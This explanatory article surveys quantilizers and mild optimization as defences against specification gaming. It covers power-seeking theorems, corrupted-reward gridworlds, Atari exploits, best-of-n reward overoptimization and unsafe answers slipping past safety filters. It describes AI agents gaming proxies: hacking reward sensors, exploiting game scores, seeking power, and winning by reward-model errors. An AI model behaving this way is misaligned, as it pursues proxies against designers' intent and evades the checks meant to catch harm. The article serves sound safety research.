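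*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing offers little advantage over the generative model that supplies the base distribution. Any extra power a quantilizer has comes with extra danger, because the factor of 1/q applies to good and bad actions alike. Another objection in the post is the amount of computing required. The simplest way to find an action in the top 1% is to draw about 100 samples and score them all. For a q of one in a million, this takes about a million samples.

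The objection is strong when a task needs a very small q, but weaker when ordinary plans already do the task fairly well. In the trading example, the 10% quantilizer multiplies the hidden cost by ten, from $600 to $6,000, but raises the average profit by about $46,000 and needs only about ten samples.

*Mild optimization* adds a concern about the long run. If a very good future is very unlikely as things stand, a quantilizer would seem to aim for something less, because aiming for that future would raise its probability too much. This drawback is serious for an agent meant to shape the distant future but hardly matters for one meant to paint a car.

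Taylor herself raised a subtler problem with side effects that cancel out. Ordinary actions may, through chains of accidents, have very good or very bad effects years later. Suppose half of all actions eventually make the world $1 million better than the proxy indicates, and half make it $1 million worse. People can't tell which are which, so the side effects of their actions cancel out on average. But a very capable agent might be able to tell, and if the harmful half happened to score higher on the proxy, a 10% quantilizer would choose only from that half.

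The theorem does not prevent this, because its bound includes hidden costs without subtracting hidden benefits. In this example, the base distribution's average hidden cost is $500,000, although its average effect is zero. Taylor left open how much of a problem this would be in practice. Ryan Carey later extended the analysis to hidden effects that can be good as well as bad.

### What happens when the base distribution is not human

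One critic dismissed the quantilizer as, for practical purposes, a maximizer with a short output. The argument treats strategies as computer programs. If the base distribution favours short programs, as it does when a coin toss decides each bit, a particular n-bit program has a base probability of very roughly 1/2ⁿ. A quantilizer with a q of that size then scores at least as well as the best n-bit program, because every program in its top slice is at least as good.

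In the other direction, a maximizer can use a short program that generates a long pseudorandom list of strategies from the base distribution. About one strategy in 2ⁿ falls in the quantilizer's top slice, so the first such strategy should appear within roughly the first 2ⁿ entries, and the maximizer can specify its position in about n bits. By this estimate, a 1% quantilizer performs about as well as a maximizer with 7 bits of output, and a one-in-a-million quantilizer about as well as one with 20 bits, apart from a fixed overhead. MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and had not been satisfied with that approach, so the critic saw no reason to be satisfied with quantilizers.

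The equivalence concerns proxy scores and does not settle how safe either agent is. It is also very loose if the overhead is large. With an overhead of 100 bits, the argument matches a 1% quantilizer with a maximizer that has somewhere between 7 and 107 bits of output. And the first half of the argument requires a base distribution that gives every short program a fair chance. A distribution based on human behaviour does not, because there are short programs that almost nobody would run. The critic has a good case against quantilizing over arbitrary programs, but Taylor's safety argument applies only to distributions there is reason to trust.

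Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) studies a wide range of decision rules, including quantilizing. Seeking power here means keeping many options open, for instance by staying alive. In the paper's simplest example, Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 to him, in some order. Of the six possible orders, a maximizer dies in the two where death is worth 10 and survives in the other four.

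The same tendency appears with a quantilizer that gives all three outcomes a base probability of one third. If q is two thirds, it chooses between the two best outcomes with equal probability. It always survives in the two orders where death is worth 0, and has an even chance of surviving in the other four.

Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version. Suppose that one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, as the two fruits contain two copies of the single outcome of dying, and that the choices as a whole have a matching symmetry. If you reassign any utility function's values to the outcomes in every possible way, at least n times as many of the resulting functions make a quantilizer favour the larger set as make it favour the smaller one. They prove similar results for satisficers, for agents that take the best of a few random options, and even for agents that minimize utility.

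The result shows that choosing at random among the better options does not, by itself, remove the tendency to seek power. But it applies only to quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, which gives every available option the same probability. This includes the case q = 100%, where the agent ignores its utility function and picks any option at random. Pac-Man then survives two times in three because two of the three outcomes require it. At least part of the tendency therefore comes from the base distribution.

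Turner and Tadepalli also have a broader theorem, for decisions that depend only on the expected utilities of the options. It does not cover a quantilizer that imitates people, because the quantilizer's choices also depend on how common each option is. Taylor proposed using a base distribution that makes dangerous options rare. If people in some position seize control of their organization once in a million times, a 1% quantilizer that imitates them does so at most once in 10,000, whatever its utility function. This limit does not protect against kinds of power that people seek routinely. If one person in 50 would respond to a task by first raising a lot of money, and this helped with the task more than anything else, a 1% quantilizer might do it every time.

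### A thousand choices in a row

The 1/q limit applies to a single choice. Suppose the 1% quantilizer independently picks a new trading plan every day. Its chance of getting through 1,000 days without a crash is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. The human trader's chance is about 90.5%.

If the market recovered after each crash, the quantilizer would cause ten crashes on average and the trader a tenth of one, so the average harm would still be within the factor of 100. That limit offers little reassurance if nobody recovers from the first crash.

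Repetition also weakens the guarantee when the harm depends on a combination of choices. Taylor gave an example in which an agent plays two games, naming a number between 0 and 1 in each and earning that amount. The base distribution makes all numbers equally likely. If a 12.5% quantilizer treats the two games as one decision, it picks at random among the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. If it plays each game separately, both numbers are always at least 0.875, which happens only once in 64 times under the base distribution. If all of the hidden harm came from those pairs, playing separately would cause 64 times the expected harm of the base distribution, while treating the games as one decision would cause only 8 times as much.

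Taylor showed why it is risky to try to avoid this by assuming that hidden costs add up from one choice to the next. Imagine an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, with a fair coin toss as its base distribution. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. The AI could spell out the code of a dangerous AI without ever making an action more than twice as likely as the coin toss does. If costs added up, it could be at most twice as costly as the coin toss, yet the coin would produce that exact sequence only once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ attempts. Taylor did not expect quantilizing each choice separately to produce such a sequence, but she argued that the assumption would fail to rule it out.

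An agent can restore the original guarantee by quantilizing once, over policies for the whole period. But the trader's policy already has a 9.5% chance of a crash in 1,000 days. The guarantee limits a 1% quantilizer to 100 times that risk, which is more than 100% and therefore no limit. Designers would need a base distribution that is safe over the whole period, not just on a typical day. Choosing only once also allows much less optimization. To match an agent that picks from the better half of its options at each of 20 separate decisions, an agent that chooses once needs a q of about one in a million.

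Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, offered a partial answer, quantilal control, in 2018. Her agent acts in a world with a finite number of states. In each state, its action leads to other states with known probabilities. It earns a known reward in each state and may suffer a hidden penalty. The designers know only an upper limit on the average penalty under a reference policy, which serves as the base distribution.

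The agent chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result when an opponent sets the penalties. To find a policy's guaranteed result, the agent divides the share of time it would spend in each state by the share the reference policy spends there. The largest ratio determines the worst possible penalty. For example, if a robot spends 2% of its time in the cellar under the reference policy and would spend 40% there under a new policy, the ratio is 20, so the hidden penalty could be at least 20 times as high as under the reference policy.

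This method takes the whole future into account. If a crash is permanent and all 1,000 days count equally, then on average the market spends about 5% of the period crashed under the human trader and about 90% under the quantilizer that chooses separately each day. The ratio is almost 19, so Kosoy's agent would reject the quantilizer's policy unless the extra profit outweighed a penalty of that size.

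Kosoy proved that when later rewards are discounted at a constant rate, the best policy of this kind can depend only on the current state, though it may have to choose at random. An early version of the work included an efficient method for approximating such a policy. Kosoy (2018) then showed in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* how to find an exact one in polynomial time, which means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In this sense, planning with the safeguard is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

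The answer is partial because each penalty must belong to a single state. The agent would miss the harm in a million trades that spell out a program unless its states recorded every trade so far, which would create far too many states for any computer to handle. Kosoy's agent also needs to know in advance how its world works and which state it is in. She left for later work agents that learn and worlds that the agent can only partly observe.

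## Quantilizers tested in gridworlds and video games

The proofs about quantilizers assume an agent that already knows how well each option scores, but a reinforcement learning agent has to learn by trial and error which behaviour earns reward. In 2017 and 2019, researchers adapted the quantilizer to learning agents and tested it on small tasks, each with a flaw in the proxy that they had introduced or already knew about.

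### Rewards that are false in some places

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose reward signal is wrong in some situations. One example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In their model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only an observed reward, the proxy. The two are equal in most states and differ in the "corrupt" ones. An agent's regret is the true reward it loses per step compared with an agent that knew all the true rewards from the start.

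Without further assumptions, no agent can do well. Every world has a mirror world with the same observed rewards, in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r. An agent sees the same things in both worlds and so behaves identically, which means its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step. If it does well in one, it does badly in the other. For example, the robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes.

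Everitt and colleagues therefore assumed that only a few states are corrupt. They also assumed that the agent can reach any state from any other and stay there, and that high true reward is common. At least half the states must have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth must have 0.9 or more, and so on.

Even in such a friendly world, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can end up with almost no true reward, and so can an agent that knows some rewards are false and treats the observed reward only as evidence. The second agent has no way to find out which states are corrupt, so it settles in the state that looks best given its beliefs, and that state may be corrupt. If two states out of 2,000 are corrupt, either agent can have a regret of 0.9995.

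### A random choice above a threshold

The quantilizing agent in this model moves at random until it has visited every state. It then lists the states with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random and stays there.

Suppose again that two of 2,000 states are corrupt, and set δ to 0.968. At least 63 or so states are truly worth that much. In the worst case, both corrupt states are also on the list and are worth nothing, so the agent picks one of them about 3% of the time. Otherwise it earns at least 0.968, for an average of about 0.94 and a regret of about 0.06. A threshold of 0.99 would guarantee only about 0.89, because the list might be as short as 20 states and the two corrupt ones would make up a tenth of it. A threshold of 0.8 would make a corrupt choice very unlikely but would let in many mediocre states. In general, if m of N states are corrupt, the best threshold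 is 1 − √(m/N), and the regret is then at most

1 − (1 − √(m/N))²

Unlike Taylor's quantilizer, this agent uses a uniform base distribution over states, and its protection depends on the assumption that corrupt states are rare compared with good ones. The agent also has to visit every state before it chooses, which would be dangerous in a world where some states do lasting harm. The model excludes such harm by assuming that the agent can always return from any state it visits.

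How well randomizing works depends heavily on what the agent randomizes over. Suppose one door leads to an honest room worth 0.99, and 99 doors lead to a corrupt room that shows a reward of 1 but is worth nothing. An agent that picks a door at random ends up in the corrupt room 99% of the time, while one that picks a room at random ends up there half the time. Similarly, an agent that can't stay in one place shouldn't simply pick at random among high-scoring policies, because they may all exploit the same corrupt state in different ways. Everitt and colleagues designed a more general agent that chooses among policies that get their reward from separate sets of states, and favours those that draw on many states. They called it unsuitable for practical use, because it would have to evaluate every policy first.

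They also guessed how a quantilizer would handle a well-known failure in a boat-racing game, where an agent learned to circle a lagoon and repeatedly hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantilizer that gave up about 20% of the score could choose from a large range of winning strategies. A robot that seized control of its own reward signal might gain far more than 20%, so a quantilizer might have to give up much more observed reward to avoid doing the same.

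"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" presents quantilizing as a fallback for when an agent can't learn about a state while it is somewhere else. For instance, a robot could ask a person in the kitchen how valuable showering is. If at most m states distort what the agent learns, and it can check a reward from more than 2m states, a majority vote gives the correct reward.

### Twenty-five tiles

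Everitt and colleagues tested the quantilizing agent in a gridworld, a board of 25 tiles on which an agent moves from tile to tile. One, two or four tiles were goals worth 0.9, one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared it with two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. The ordinary version took the action with the highest estimate nine times in ten and otherwise moved at random. The "softmax" version chose every action with a probability that rose with its estimated value. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps.

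| Average true reward | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Even draw among the goals and the corrupt tile (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Its observed reward was about 0.92, close to that of most quantilizing agents, so someone watching only this proxy would have seen little difference between them.

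With two or four goals, the quantilizing agents did roughly as well as predicted in the last row of the table. With one goal, they did worse than predicted, and much worse at the two higher thresholds. All three thresholds lie between the value of an empty tile and the value of a goal, so they should all produce the same list and result. The gap is far too large to be chance over 100 runs, and Everitt and colleagues do not explain it. Perhaps the program did not match the design exactly.

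The regret bound does not apply to this board either, because it requires plentiful reward and most tiles are worth only 0.1. Results also vary widely around the averages, because an agent that chooses one tile and stays there gets either about 0.9 or nothing. With four goals, it should settle permanently on the corrupt tile in one run out of five.

### What the demonstrations have to make up for

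Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, went back to human behaviour as the base distribution. He split the true value of an action into two parts:

V = U + I

U is the explicit reward, or proxy. I is the implicit reward, which covers everything the designer cares about but left out of U, and it can be positive or negative. The agent has no access to I, but it has human demonstrations, which are "k-adequate" if their average implicit reward is at least −k. A teacher can therefore leave something out of the instructions as long as their own behaviour mostly gets it right, like a driving instructor who forgets to mention pedestrians but always avoids them.

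Carey then asked which strategy guarantees the highest true value when an opponent can choose any I that fits the demonstrations. The answer depends on how high or low a single action's implicit reward can be.

If implicit reward has an upper limit c, the quantilizer gives the best guarantee:

E_Q[U] − (k + (1 − q)c)/q

With c = 0, this is Taylor's original result. A higher c weakens the guarantee, because hidden benefits in ordinary actions can mask hidden harm in the top-scoring ones. In the stock-trading example, where k is $600, a 10% quantilizer's hidden loss is at most $6,000 if no plan can be better than it looks. But if any plan might be up to $1,000 better than it looks, the opponent can give that bonus to the bottom 90% of plans, which adds $900 to the trader's average. He can then put an average loss of $15,000 on the top 10% without making the trader's average worse than −$600.

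The quantilizer loses its advantage if implicit reward has a lower limit but no upper one, because either maximizing or imitating the trader then gives a better guarantee. Suppose no plan can hide more than $10,000 of harm, while hidden benefits can be as large as the opponent likes. The opponent can then put the full $10,000 of harm on every plan in the quantilizer's slice and make up for it with benefits elsewhere. The quantilizer averages $95,900 on the proxy, so it is guaranteed only $85,900. A maximizer can also lose $10,000, but it scores $1 million on the proxy, so it is guaranteed $990,000. If a plan could hide $6 million of harm, both would risk losing millions, and the best choice would be to imitate the trader, for a guaranteed $49,500.

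When implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. The opponent can add a loss of any size to each plan in the top 10% and a gain one-ninth as large to each of the others. The trader's average does not change, but the quantilizer suffers the whole loss. The same trick works against any strategy that departs from the demonstrations, since such a strategy must choose some actions more often than people do and others less often. This is the most extreme form of Taylor's problem of side effects that cancel out.

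### Three games and their exploits

Carey tested quantilizers on three games from a standard collection, with a new proxy in two and a new true objective in the third.

In Mountain Car, a car starts in a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to the right. The true objective takes away a point for every time step, so finishing sooner scores higher. The proxy instead rewarded the car at each step for how far right it was. The maximizer learned to stay on the right-hand hill without finishing, because reaching the flag ends the game and stops the reward. The experimenter had played the 901 demonstration games by hand.

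Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. It earns true reward for staying in the game and for moving forward. The proxy was how far it leaned forward at the ankle, averaged over the attempt. This was a fairly sensible choice, because leaning went along with good performance when people controlled the robot. The maximizer leaned forward and fell over, a clear case of extremal Goodhart. Carey and a student volunteer produced 3,835 demonstrations in about four hours, or one every four seconds. (Their individual totals add up to 3,735.)

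In the Atari game Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score. A player can run up points by trapping the ball between the upper-right bumpers and repeatedly nudging the table. Carey assumed that the designer wants a high score without this trick, and defined true reward as the score minus a penalty for the share of time the ball spends between those bumpers. The maximizer used the trick. The 380 demonstrations came from a public collection of recorded games.

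To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score, kept the top fraction q (50%, 25%, 10% or 1%), and trained a neural network to predict what the player did in each situation. The imitator learned the same way, but from all the demonstrations. The maximizers learned by reinforcement learning on the proxy, without using the demonstrations.

### The result depends on the comparison

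All three maximizers scored high on the proxy and low on the true objective, and the quantilizers beat them in every game. This is unsurprising, because Carey had chosen proxies with a known exploit, and a network that copies people is unlikely to discover an exploit that people rarely use. In Pinball, how badly the maximizer loses also depends on how heavily the designer chooses to penalize the exploit.

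Imitation is the more informative comparison, because the imitator has the same protection as the quantilizer. A quantilizer is worth having only if selecting by the proxy improves on plain copying. In Hopper, it improved substantially on copying at q = 1%, but only a little at the larger fractions. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator, so in those two games at least, selecting by the proxy did not help them beat the maximizer.

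Carey wrote in the study's abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines, and Krakovna (2019) wrote in the *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that it did better than both imitation and reinforcement learning in all three environments. Carey's own results for Mountain Car and Pinball contradict this.

The quantilizers did best in Hopper, contrary to what theory would have predicted. Of the three games, the quantilizer has a guarantee only in Pinball, because the implicit reward there is a penalty and can never rise above zero. In Hopper and Mountain Car, implicit reward has no limit in either direction.

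The results do not refute the theorem, which does not imply that a quantilizer will outdo imitation. The theorem also describes an ideal quantilizer, whereas Carey's networks learned from a limited sample of human play and reproduced it imperfectly. In Pinball, even the proxy score showed no clear trend as q fell. An ideal quantilizer's score would have risen, so the networks probably failed to reproduce the better games. The experiment therefore hardly tested the guarantee.

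Sample size may explain part of the difference. The top 1% contains about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Pinball, which is very few to learn from. Carey's explanation for Hopper is that the top demonstrations by proxy score were also better by the true objective, so the network had better examples to copy. In Mountain Car, the proxy score rose as q fell, but the true reward was no higher than with imitation. Ranking by position may have favoured demonstrations that lingered on the right-hand hill.

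With only five random seeds per agent, small differences between quantilizers and imitators could easily be noise. All three games are tiny compared with the tasks that worried Yudkowsky and Taylor, and people could see each exploit as soon as it happened. The exploits were also known in advance, which makes them a poor substitute for unforeseen maxima, and Carey could score his agents on the true objective only because he had written it down himself.

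### Later tests

Few people have followed up this work. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a topic page last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and most of the posts it lists are theory. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 safety plan from Google DeepMind, is also sceptical. It argues that limiting optimization restricts all of an agent's planning, so it would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard. Carey's games can't settle whether this prediction is right, because their proxies were so bad at the extreme that giving up proxy score sacrificed nothing of value. With a proxy that is right most of the time, the same restraint could reduce performance substantially.

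Five researchers led by Benjamin Kolb tested quantilizers again in early 2025 at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. In his proposal, *Scalable Soft Optimization*, Kolb treated a whole run of a task as one option. The agent needs a base policy, an existing way of behaving that supplies the base distribution. If 1% of the base policy's runs reach a certain total reward, picking at random among those runs is 1% quantilizing.

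Most tasks are too complex for an agent to do this exactly, so Kolb proposed approximating it with a training method that rewards a high score but also favours staying close to the base policy. Kolb modified this method by capping the total reward at the threshold. Once a run reaches the cap, the agent gains nothing by moving further from the base policy. With the cap alone, an agent could still flood the workshop to be slightly surer of a full cauldron. Favouring the base policy discourages this, because any gain in certainty has to outweigh the penalty for unusual behaviour. The approximation works less well when chance plays a part, because some runs reach the threshold by luck, and an agent that learns from them may take too much or too little risk.

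The team compared its versions of quantilizing with the usual method, which has the same pull towards the base policy but no cap. According to *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, quantilizing did better in both settings, a classical multi-step task and a language model. The summary gives no scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The team called quantilization "empirically underexplored" and had trouble finding tasks with a suitable base policy. For a language model, Kolb had suggested an obvious base policy, the model before it was trained on the proxy.

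## Picking the best of several answers from a language model

In best-of-n sampling, a program gives a language model the same prompt n times, scores the answers, and returns the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers adopted the method because it improves answers without further training. It also works much like a quantilizer with q = 1/n, where the language model supplies the base distribution and the reward model is the proxy.

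### The same limit as a quantilizer

The program can return an answer only if the model produces it at least once in n attempts. If the model gives that answer with probability p, the chance that it appears is at most np, so best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as the model alone does. Taylor's guarantee depends only on this limit, so the expected hidden cost of best-of-n is at most n times that of the model.

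Best-of-n and quantilization still differ in detail. *BOND* (2024), which trains a model to imitate best-of-n, derives the exact distribution of the answers that best-of-n picks. When the model almost never repeats an answer, best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the fraction of the model's answers that score lower. With n = 10, the factor is 10 for the best answer, about 3.9 for one at the 90th percentile and 0.02 for the median. A 10% quantilizer instead multiplies the probability of every answer in the top tenth by 10 and drops the rest.

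Under the same limit, the quantilizer's answers lie on average at the 95th percentile of the proxy, compared with about the 91st for best-of-10. But unlike best-of-n, the quantilizer requires the cut-off for the top tenth, which in practice means drawing extra answers to estimate it.

### Three possible answers

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. A model has three possible answers to a prompt:

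| Answer | Probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score gives 60% weight to true quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature, which is strongest in the third answer. The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly, so someone who checked it on a few typical outputs would find nothing wrong.

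Gans uses the example to study training, but the same numbers show what best-of-n does. The third answer wins whenever it appears at all, and it fails to appear in n attempts with probability 0.98ⁿ. The second answer wins only if every attempt produces it, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. The first answer wins the rest of the time, with probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ. The expected true quality is therefore

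0.9 × (0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ) + 0.6 × 0.49ⁿ + 0.4 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ)

When n is 4, the relevant powers are 0.98⁴, which is about 0.922, and 0.49⁴, which is about 0.058. The three answers win with probabilities of about 0.865, 0.058 and 0.078, so the expected quality is 0.84.

| n | First wins | Second wins | Third wins | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
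| 4 | 86.5% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 81.6% | 0.1% | 18.3% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 13.3% | 0% | 86.7% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

True quality is highest at n = 4. From n = 19 onwards, it is lower than if the program had returned the model's first attempt. The proxy score keeps rising as n increases. The first few attempts help because they nearly eliminate the second answer. After that, further attempts mostly make the third answer more likely to appear.

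At n = 4, the third answer is chosen 7.8% of the time, just under the limit of 8% (four times 2%). At n = 100, the limit would be 200%, so it gives no protection. A 50% quantilizer would do better than best-of-n at any setting, because its sharp cut-off removes the second answer without making the third more than twice as likely. It would return the first answer 96% of the time and the third 4%, for an average quality of 0.88.

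### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in real language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its choices. They then used a proxy to pick the best of n answers and scored that answer with the gold model.

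The average gold score first rose with n and then fell. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues used KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one, with the average taken over the new distribution. For best-of-n they calculated it as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

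R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α describes how quickly selection helps at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the gain. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The peak was at a different point for each proxy because α and β both changed smoothly with the proxy's size. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

If α/2β is 2, for example, the gain peaks at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 answers. The formula has the gain falling back to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers. With best-of-n, the gain falls slowly past the peak as answers are added, because each further step in d requires many more answers than the last.

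Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where its predictions fit the data well. They also compared two language models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so using a more capable model did not allow much more selection before the score began to fall.

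They attribute the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length even when it no longer helps. Regressional error with normally distributed noise would have slowed the rise in the gold score but not reversed it.

One of Gao and colleagues' sample prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and the gold model rated it above the sponge. They note that single prompts do not follow the average curve. The pothole answer also shows a weakness of the design, since the gold model is only a stand-in for people and can score a wrong answer above the right one.

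### How general the downturn is

A decline also appears where researchers can check the answers directly. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the share of correct solutions to GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as n grows. The decline is therefore unlikely to be just an artifact of gold reward models.

An imperfect proxy does not always make the chosen answer worse as the number of attempts grows. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a proxy that adds the same constant to every answer's true quality. Its scores are all wrong, but it still ranks the answers correctly, so more attempts never make the result worse on average. In a mathematical model of an AI judge, *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds a best number of attempts, beyond which more make the result worse, only when the judge's standards are far enough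 from the true ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) also finds that hard selection backfires on some datasets but not on others.

Training the proxy on more data raises the peak, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for training each proxy. The highest gain that best-of-n could reach grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. A 500-fold increase in M, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

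Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a proxy can support grows with log M. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n, doubling the comparisons should support roughly twice as many attempts. A developer can use this to adjust n as the data grows, but not to choose the initial n. Aouad and colleagues used the gold model's scores to find the peak for each proxy.

### Choosing how hard to select

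*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* compares the downturn to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. With more candidates, the top score is more likely to belong to an answer whose proxy score is too high. The paper proposes hedging, which means using the proxy's scores without fully trusting the highest one.

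One way to hedge is to choose a smaller n. Another is soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the answer's proxy score. At λ = 0 all n answers are equally likely to be picked, and at very large λ the method is effectively ordinary best-of-n.

In the three-answer example, suppose that 100 attempts produce the first answer 49 times, the second 49 times and the third twice. Ordinary selection returns the third, which has a quality of 0.4. Soft selection with λ = 30 returns the first answer about 92% of the time and the third about 7%, for an average quality of 0.86. With λ = 300, the average quality falls back to 0.43, so soft selection still requires choosing a suitable λ instead of a suitable n.

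HedgeTune, the paper's algorithm for making that choice, needs a set of answers with both proxy scores and true scores. It converts each proxy score into a percentile u. For ordinary best-of-n, it can then calculate the average true score for any n by weighting each answer by n × uⁿ⁻¹, the same factor as in *BOND*. It searches for the n at which this average stops rising. The search is easy because, as the paper proves, the average has at most one turning point.

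In one test, the researchers took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of scores. With about 50 or more attempts, soft selection with a well-chosen λ got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In another test, they trained small proxies on the choices of a gold model, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. Soft selection could stay at the peak in cases where ordinary best-of-n passed it and declined. Some proxies' scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, and for those the best setting ignored the proxy and returned an ordinary answer.

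Softer selection does not always help much. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on robot-control models, choosing among 75 candidates at a time. The paper describes the improvement as modest, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error.

The greater difficulty with HedgeTune is that it requires true scores. Its designers say these are needed only for a one-time calibration, and suggest getting them from a stronger reward model or an AI judge that would be too expensive to run on every answer. This is practical, but the stronger model or judge is a second proxy, and the calibration is only as good as its scores.

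A calibration set can also miss rare errors. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful and has the highest proxy score of all. A set of 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of containing no such answer, in which case the developer would see no reason to limit n. Best-of-10,000 would then return a harmful answer about 63% of the time. The factor-of-n limit has the advantage over calibration that it holds even if nobody has seen the error, but at n = 10,000 it is too loose to be useful. A developer who has checked 1,000 answers therefore has little basis for using an n much larger than 1,000.

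### When the safety filter is also a proxy

Developers often add a filter to block harmful answers. The program draws n answers, discards those that a safety model classifies as unsafe, and returns the remaining answer that the reward model scores highest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, point out that the safety model is a proxy too. It will let some unsafe answers through, and the reward model may then give them the highest scores.

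This can happen even with a very accurate filter. Suppose only 1% of a model's answers are unsafe yet pass the filter, but these outscore every safe answer. Best-of-100 will return one of them about 63% of the time, and best-of-500 about 99% of the time.

Picking the highest-scoring answer can favour unsafe answers even when the reward model does not score them higher on average. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of answers were safe, 1% were unsafe but could pass the filter, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The safe answers had a true value of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors were five times as large for the unsafe ones. With one attempt, 2.3% of the returned answers were unsafe. With 8,192 attempts, 99.96% were unsafe, because the highest score almost always came from an unsafe answer with a large error in its favour.

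They then tested real models on 714 prompts from collections designed to provoke harmful answers. The language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave 256 answers to each prompt, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 filtered them. A separate classifier, from the HarmBench safety benchmark, determined which answers counted as unsafe. With a reward model called Beaver, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one attempt to 13.4% with 256.

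With another reward model, Skywork, the share of unsafe results fell to 6.8%. The candidate answers, the filter and the safety labels were the same, so the difference came entirely from how the two reward models ranked the answers. With 256 attempts, only 1.6% of results were unsafe because no safe answer had passed the filter. In the other unsafe results, safe and unsafe answers had both passed, and the reward model scored an unsafe one highest. These made up 11.7% of all results with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

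The increase with Beaver is a factor of about 1.5, far below the factor of 256 that the general limit allows. The limit describes the worst case, and the reward model's preferences in this experiment were nowhere near it. But the limit would also not have given a developer a useful guarantee, because harmful answers to hostile prompts are too common, even after filtering. Even a 10% quantilizer, choosing among answers of which 9.1% are unsafe, could return unsafe ones 91% of the time in the worst case.

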